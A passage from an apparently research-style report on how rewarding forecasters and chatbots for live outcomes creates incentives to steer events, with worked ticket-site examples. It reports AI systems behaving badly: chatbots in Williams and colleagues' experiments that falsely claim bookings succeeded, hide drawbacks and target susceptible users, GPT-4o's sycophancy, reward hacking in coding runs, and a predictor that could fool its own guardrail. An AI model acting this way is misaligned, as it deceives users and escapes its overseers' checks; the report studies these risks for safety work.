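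Users' choice of task can have a similar effect. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, points out that an A/B test scores each language model on the requests it attracts, and gives an invented example with two email-writing models. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on 30%. Users who get an excellent reply then ask for something harder. The new model gives more excellent replies, so it gets more difficult requests, and its success rate over two rounds is about 81%, compared with about 87% for the old model. The old model therefore wins the A/B test, although it is no better on routine requests and worse on difficult ones. Li notes that a model could also raise its average by steering users towards easy requests.

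### When the comparison can't see influence

All of this assumes that each model's forecasts affect separate events. If the site splits visitors instead of concerts, both models forecast the same concert and are scored on the same result. Sharing the result cancels the credit for influence, much as it does within a GRPO group. Suppose half the visitors see 0.25, half see one-sixth, and the audience responds to the average. The chance of a sell-out is then about 24.2% for both models. The 0.25 model scores better by 0.0056 because its forecast is closer to that chance, and about 1,300 concerts are enough to detect the difference.

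If one model forecasts 0.1 and the other forecasts 0.5, the average is 0.3 and 30% of the concerts sell out. Both forecasts are off by 0.2, so both score 0.25 and the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

A public that responds slowly can mislead the test in another way. Zheng and Zhao (2025) argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that live tests of recommenders often favour the current model, because its recommendations shaped the user data on which engineers test the new one. The ticket site would have this problem if the chance of a sell-out moved only a tenth of the way towards its new level each week.

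Suppose the 0.1 model takes over some venues where the 0.5 model has run for years. In the first week, 46% of their concerts still sell out, and the new model's score is worse than the incumbent's, at 0.378 against 0.25. Its weekly score becomes better than the incumbent's in week 7, but its average over the whole test doesn't until week 14. A test that ends before then keeps the 0.5 model, so selection rewards slow influence only when tests run long enough.

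### The GPT-4o update

Live tests favoured an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, for the wrong reason, and OpenAI later withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

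Before a launch, OpenAI normally runs offline tests, has experts try the model, checks its safety and then runs a small A/B test. The A/B test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. For this update, the offline tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' doubts because of the positive user signals, and later called that the wrong decision.

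The user signals measured approval, which a model can get by agreeing with people. Like other rewards with no accuracy term, approval doesn't limit how far a model can go to get it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This case involved more than selection, however. The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. So training probably produced much of the behaviour, and selection failed to filter it out. OpenAI gives no figures for the A/B test, and its account doesn't show that the model changed what users believed or wanted. OpenAI also says that each change had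 looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. A company that approves each change on its own live result can miss such combined effects.

### Ruling out selection by consequences

Bengio and colleagues prohibit selecting versions of their Predictor by error measured after deployment because, they argue, this would create pressure to steer the world. Engineers may select versions using only metrics computed from the fixed training dataset.

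Their safety argument shows why a little selection could matter. They expect dangerous Predictors to be rare at any given level of training loss, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack, which a search finds reliably only with some signal that it is getting closer. Live scores could provide that signal. Suppose a harmful pattern needs five unrelated quirks, each present in one variant in 20. By chance, only one variant in 3.2 million would have all five. But if each quirk improves the live score by itself, a few rounds of choosing the best of 20 variants could collect them one at a time.

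A single choice is much less dangerous. Picking one model from k candidates multiplies the chance of getting any particular kind of model by at most k, so choosing between two can at most double it. Selection pressure builds when the choice is repeated over many variants, but only if each step makes a detectable difference to the live score. The sample sizes above suggest that weak influence on forecasts would be too small to detect.

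A developer who followed the ban strictly would lose a way to find problems that offline tests miss. OpenAI's offline tests missed the sycophancy, and live use exposed it within days. The rollback was itself a choice between two versions based on how one behaved after deployment. The ban covers algorithmic signals in the training process, so a human decision to withdraw a harmful model may fall outside it. But if engineers kept producing replacements until one drew no complaints, they would be selecting for models that avoid complaints, and some of those might only hide the problem better.

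Giving up live metrics would be a bigger loss for an assistant like Cursor's Composer than for a forecaster, because users' reactions are the best evidence of whether the assistant helps them. Developers can instead evaluate a forecaster on old questions, whose answers are already known. The main weakness of those answers is that the forecasts published at the time influenced them, but repeated retraining mostly corrects this error at the ticket site.

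Offline tests can also rank models differently from live ones, and sometimes the offline ranking is right. In the email example, comparing both models on the same requests picks the better one. According to Li, the two methods must agree when the new model's lead on shared requests is large compared with how far it shifts what users ask and how unevenly it performs across tasks. A company can estimate all three from past data before deciding whether it needs a live test.

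A forecaster's developer can also keep live tests but remove the reward for influence. The site could continue publishing the current model's forecasts, hide the new model's, as in Dai's training design, and score both against the results. This would preserve the current fixed point. If the site publishes 0.5, a hidden model that forecasts 0.1 scores 0.41 and loses. Someone would have to decide openly whether a different fixed point would be better for the people affected. Bengio and colleagues want their Scaffold to make such decisions by audited rules.

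A developer can also run live tests just to measure influence, by randomising forecasts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an extreme version, which predicts yes or no for each case by coin toss and compares the outcomes of the two groups. The people in the test get useless forecasts, so a developer would want to run it only where a wrong forecast does little harm.

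## Does rewarded influence on particular outcomes grow into a general tendency to steer?

In the earlier examples, each reward for influence went to something specific, such as the number published for one concert, the sentence beside it, or a whole model that scored well in live use. But a large model uses the same parameters for questions about concerts, elections and banks, so what it learns from one kind of question can change its answers to the others.

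Training could lead to *shading*, where the model gives slightly distorted numbers on some kinds of question. It could lead to a *wording habit*, such as adding "seats are usually available on the night" because that sentence tended to go with good scores. Or it could lead to a *goal*, where the model chooses whatever number or wording will make an event more predictable, even on questions unlike any in its training. Numbers in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations from assumed responses.

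At the ticket site, shading and a goal can produce the same forecasts. Their forecasts differ in the earlier self-defeating case, f(p) = 0.3 − 0.2p, where a high forecast discourages fans and the best-scoring forecast is 0.286.

| What training left behind | Forecast where fans follow it | Forecast where it puts them off | Expected Brier score where it puts them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
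| Shading | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.2056 |
| A goal | 0.167 | 0.286 | 0.1857 |

A model with only a habit of shading its forecasts will keep shading them where this no longer improves its score, while a model with the goal of improving its score through influence will adapt to the audience. The same test works for wording. Suppose a concert has a 75% chance of selling out, and the reassuring sentence lowers that to 71%. If the forecast stays at 75%, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.1875 to 0.2075. A model with the habit would still add the sentence. A model with the goal would switch to "similar shows sold out early", which raises the chance to 79% and improves the expected score to 0.1675.

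### What would count as steering?

Any forecast that people act on changes the event a little, so influence alone can't be the test for steering. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives formal definitions for a related problem, an AI system that can change what a person wants. A policy influences the person if their preferences develop differently than they would under an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. If even one didn't, the system could maximise the objective without influencing them.

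In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to keep showing him the theories. The objective creates an incentive to influence Bob, although he originally preferred never to see the theories.

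We can adapt the definition to forecasts by replacing Bob's preferences with the probability of an event, and inaction with publishing nothing. Suppose, as before, that 22% of concerts sell out when no forecast appears. The accurate forecast of 0.25 counts as influence because it raises the chance to 25%. A forecast of 0.1 is wrong by 12 points but doesn't count, because it leaves the chance at 22%. Publishing nothing is therefore a poor baseline for a forecaster whose job is to publish.

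The accurate forecast is a better baseline. By that standard, an objective creates an incentive to steer if every best-scoring forecast moves the event's probability away from its value under the accurate forecast. The live Brier score creates this incentive at the ticket site, because its only best-scoring forecast is one-sixth, which gives a 23.3% chance of a sell-out, while the accurate forecast gives 25%. When several forecasts are accurate, as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are in the earlier example, there is no single baseline, and steering means choosing among the accurate forecasts by how well they score.

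An objective can reward steering even if the trained model has not learned to steer. To test whether it has, a developer could change how the audience reacts while keeping the accurate forecast the same, as in the table above. A model with a general tendency to steer would change its forecasts to follow the audience's reactions, including for audiences that were not in the training data.

The definition doesn't settle whether an influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of a system such as a tutor. They propose calling a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Only inaction meets this standard in Bob's case.

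### How a reward on some questions reaches others

Suppose fans read the forecasts for half the site's concerts, nobody reads the rest, and the model can't tell which is which. It has to give both groups the same forecast, and 0.219 scores best. That is three points too low for the concerts without readers, because the reward earned on the other concerts lowers their forecasts too. If the model can tell the groups apart, it forecasts 0.167 for concerts with readers and 0.25 for the others, and the reward no longer affects forecasts that nobody reads.

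Training on questions the model can't influence thus reduces indiscriminate shading. It puts no pressure on a model that shades only where shading pays.

Variety in the audience has a similar effect. Suppose fans follow the forecast at half the venues and react against it at the other half. If a model can't distinguish the venues, the influence terms cancel and it does best by publishing 0.25. A model that can distinguish them publishes 0.167 at the first kind and 0.286 at the second, which improves its average score by about 0.003. Varied training data therefore removes crude shading but rewards a model for anticipating how people will react. Rewarding that anticipation is the most direct route from rewarded influence to something like a goal. Still, a separate habit for each audience would earn the same reward, so the training score alone wouldn't favour a goal.

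A general tendency to steer could also come from training that never rewarded influence. In an Alignment Forum post about *oracles* (AI systems that only answer questions), Rubi and Johannes observe that historical training data contain no cases where the oracle's answer affected the outcome. Such data can't determine how the oracle will behave once its answers do have effects.

Suppose the ticket site trains on an archive from before it published forecasts, when 22% of concerts sold out. Three models could all forecast 0.22 on the archive and have the same loss. After launch, one might still publish 0.22, another might allow for readers' reactions and publish 0.25, and a third might publish 0.167, the forecast that scores best. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing that answer, and *consequence-aware* otherwise. They consider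 blindness very desirable but say they don't know how to make training produce it. They worry that a consequence-aware oracle could push the world towards predictability, since the most predictable futures might be terrible.

On live results, the three models have different expected Brier scores: 0.1833 for the model that publishes 0.167, 0.1850 for the one that publishes 0.22, and 0.1875 for the one that publishes 0.25. Lower scores are better, so training on live results would favour the steering model and rank the accurate model last.

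Experiments on coding show how a rewarded behaviour can spread between questions. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement-learning runs in which models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems and could cheat a flawed reward, which is called *reward hacking*. Takeover was the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated. Models that rarely cheated at the start could still discover the exploit and cheat often soon afterwards, and a higher starting rate didn't always mean an earlier takeover. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem all changed the timing.

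Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct answer, a cheating answer or some other answer on each problem, and lets results on one problem change the chances on others. They fitted it to ten runs of the small model and tested it on eight training setups for the larger one. Its typical error in predicting the takeover step was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same setup. They fitted the link between problems together with the rest of the simulator, so this accuracy doesn't by itself show how much of the cheating spread from one problem to another.

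The results apply only partly to forecasting. They support the idea that reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common across many questions through shared parameters. But all the questions were programming problems with similar loopholes, so the behaviour spread as a habit. Also, a successful cheat turns a failing answer into a passing one, while the reassuring sentence improves a forecaster's expected score by only 0.02.

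### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of some training spread far beyond the task. Betley and others found in 2025 that a safety-trained chat model, after further training on insecure code, could give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored" (as reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

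Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on several narrow datasets, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad advice on car maintenance. They then asked up to 1,414 unrelated questions, sampled 50 or 100 answers to each, and had other language models grade them. In most cases, models that had learned the narrow data better gave more harmful answers to the unrelated questions. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed much safer elsewhere. They cite earlier work which found that models learn general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. If the same were true of influence, a model might learn a general goal of steering outcomes more easily than many separate habits.

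The spread was uneven, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 depending on the question. A simple statistical model could predict between 20% and 50% of this variation from the original model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training. Training also shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions on the training questions and the unrelated ones. So if a forecaster learned to shade concert forecasts, the habit might carry over most to questions it represents in similar ways.

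This evidence has limited bearing on forecasters for two reasons. First, the training was supervised and copied example answers, many of them obviously harmful, whereas a forecast of 0.24 instead of 0.25 shows no such sign of bad intent. Second, a broad change in behavior need not reflect a new goal. Zhang and colleagues also trained on real answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow, and even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. They note that further training may partly erase a model's earlier safety training, which would make its answers worse without giving it a new goal.

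Learning to cheat in reinforcement learning can also affect a model's behavior more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication of the finding that models which learn to cheat this way become more misaligned on other tests, averaging four or five training runs for each setting. Training on problems with no loophole to exploit reduced the effect, as did *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable. Training on synthetic documents to implant a protective belief failed, even though tests suggested that the model had acquired the belief.

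Changing the prompt can reduce the spread, which suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine what the model learns. The spread may depend on whether the behaviour looks like cheating in the context where the model learned it. A slightly low number probably looks less like cheating than a false statement about ticket sales, so shading may spread less widely than misleading wording. These experiments did not test that difference.

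### Chatbots that targeted susceptible users

Experiments with simulated chatbot users come closest to rewarding a model for what people do after reading its words. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version of Llama and trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations started from about 128,000 generated openings across 28 settings.

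In one group of settings, a simulated user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who chose the harmful option had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training therefore rewarded the chatbot for influencing the user's choice, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the chance that the user would go ahead.

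In another group, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim success or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Much like the reassuring sentence at the ticket site, this question improved the feedback by changing what the reader does.

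Williams and colleagues then ran therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that those users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the openings didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible. Similarly, Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls mainly on tasks it was likely to fail.

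Targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and with 2% susceptible users the differences from the original model disappeared. The ticket site would have the same difficulty if only 2% of its concerts had readers who react, with a slope of 0.2, and the model published 0.167 for those concerts and accurate forecasts for the rest. An auditor would need about 160 results to show the error at two standard errors by looking only at the affected concerts, but about 420,000 by pooling all concerts.

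Mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the model look better on benchmarks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging users from making them. This new tactic developed through further rounds of training, so although the model can appear to have a goal, the experiment doesn't show that it would have found the tactic by itself.

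Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting carried over consistently to related settings, and often to different kinds of conversation. They got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that rewards for influencing people can produce selective manipulation that spreads beyond the setting where it was learned.

The experiment is weaker evidence about forecasters. The users were simulated, and the experimenters call the setup with the harmful choices unrealistic. More importantly, the model was rewarded for approval, as GPT-4o partly was in its update. The reward included no accuracy term to limit how far the model could go to win approval.

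### What the evidence leaves out

None of these experiments trained a forecaster on events that its own published forecasts had moved. Such a forecaster would face a smaller reward for influence and a penalty for inaccurate numbers. The penalty doesn't cover wording, so the forecaster would more plausibly develop a habit of misleading readers than greatly distort its numbers.

The reward also doesn't favour coordinated plans, as long as each forecast is scored only on its own concert. Training can favour such plans, but only if a developer sums scores across forecasts or selects among whole models, as in the population-based training experiments.

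Shortening the horizon, the period over which the model collects reward, doesn't remove every incentive to influence outcomes. Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of a longer horizon. The system can carry out kinds of influence that take many steps, it has more time to make up for any reward lost along the way, and the later harm from influence that backfires can count against it. In their example, clickbait raises a user's engagement today but lowers their trust later, so it is optimal only if the system ignores reward beyond the next step. The ticket site's reward resembles the clickbait case, because a forecast affects the event used to score it. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but their training became unstable at the longer horizons, so this doesn't show that long horizons are safe.

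### A bound on dangerous predictors

The remaining question is how likely training is to produce a predictor that does serious harm. Bengio and colleagues bound this probability for their Predictor, whose training ignores the consequences of its answers. The developer first names a harmful event. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind a guardrail that can withhold its answers raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen threshold, compared with giving no answers.

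They then group predictors into loss levels, so that each group contains predictors with about the same training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss level when training begins, and let C be an *enrichment factor*, the most by which training can multiply that share within a level. At any point in training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Within each level, the dangerous share starts at no more than R and training multiplies it by at most C, so it ends at no more than C times R. The average over levels can't exceed the largest share in any level, so the same bound holds overall. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can raise that share a thousandfold, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million.

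The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove. For R, they give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to miss the danger at 100 critical moments for each user. If 1% of predictors make each mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They call the figure illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence.

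A single shared habit could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once, so if 1% of predictors had it, 1% would be dangerous. Experiments on emergent misalignment make this a serious possibility, because narrow training moved answers to many unrelated questions in similar directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors line up with directions in which predictors can vary widely without much change in loss.

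### What outcome rewards do to the enrichment factor

The argument that C is small depends on training having no signal about consequences. Without one, dangerous predictors can become more common only by accident, for instance because they share some feature that training favours. Bengio and colleagues say a direct signal about consequences would make a large C unsurprising.

A reward for the outcomes of published forecasts is such a signal. The three models trained on the ticket site's archive have the same loss there, so they are in the same loss level, and training on the archive does not favor any of them. Rewarding live scores favors one of them, which is enrichment within a level.

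The amount of enrichment depends on the size of the reward. Suppose the site compares scores with and without a behaviour over many rounds, using separate concerts for each. After every round, it multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e^(d/100), where d is the difference in scores. The table shows the typical change in the odds after 100,000 rounds.

| Behaviour | Expected score advantage | Odds multiplied by |
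|---|---|---|
| Score-optimal shading, slope 0.01 | 0.0000064 | 1.006 |
| Score-optimal shading, slope 0.05 | 0.00017 | 1.2 |
| Score-optimal shading, slope 0.2 | 0.0042 | 65 |
| The reassuring sentence | 0.02 | 490 million |

Luck alone would typically change the odds by a factor of two or three in either direction, so weak shading would make no noticeable difference. But the enrichment grows exponentially with the advantage and the number of rounds. If one model in a billion initially had the habit of adding the reassuring sentence, about a third of the models would have it by the end.

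These factors apply to the rewarded behaviour, which may or may not be dangerous. If the harmful event is one of the forecast events, such as a bank run, the reward can favour behaviour that brings it about. If the harm lies elsewhere, as when a system escapes human oversight, the outcome score does not directly measure it. Whether training makes the dangerous behaviour more common would then depend on rewarded influence spreading into unrelated behaviour, and it is uncertain how far that happens for a forecaster.

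Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument that doesn't use C. With enough computing power, their Predictor approaches the honest probabilities implied by its data, so it is safe in the limit if those probabilities are safe behind the guardrail. Outcome rewards undermine this argument too. At the ticket site, more training on live scores moves the forecast closer to one-sixth, while the accurate forecast is one-quarter.

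The guardrail is also vulnerable, because it relies on the same Predictor. It compares the forecast chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer. As in Hudson's hospital, a predictor can score better by giving a false forecast for the option that isn't chosen, because nobody tests that forecast. If the Predictor forecasts the same high risk either way, releasing the answer appears to add no danger, so the guardrail lets the answer through. Harm is then likely, which makes the forecast for release accurate. Training the guardrail on the outcomes of its own decisions would reward it for letting the harm happen.
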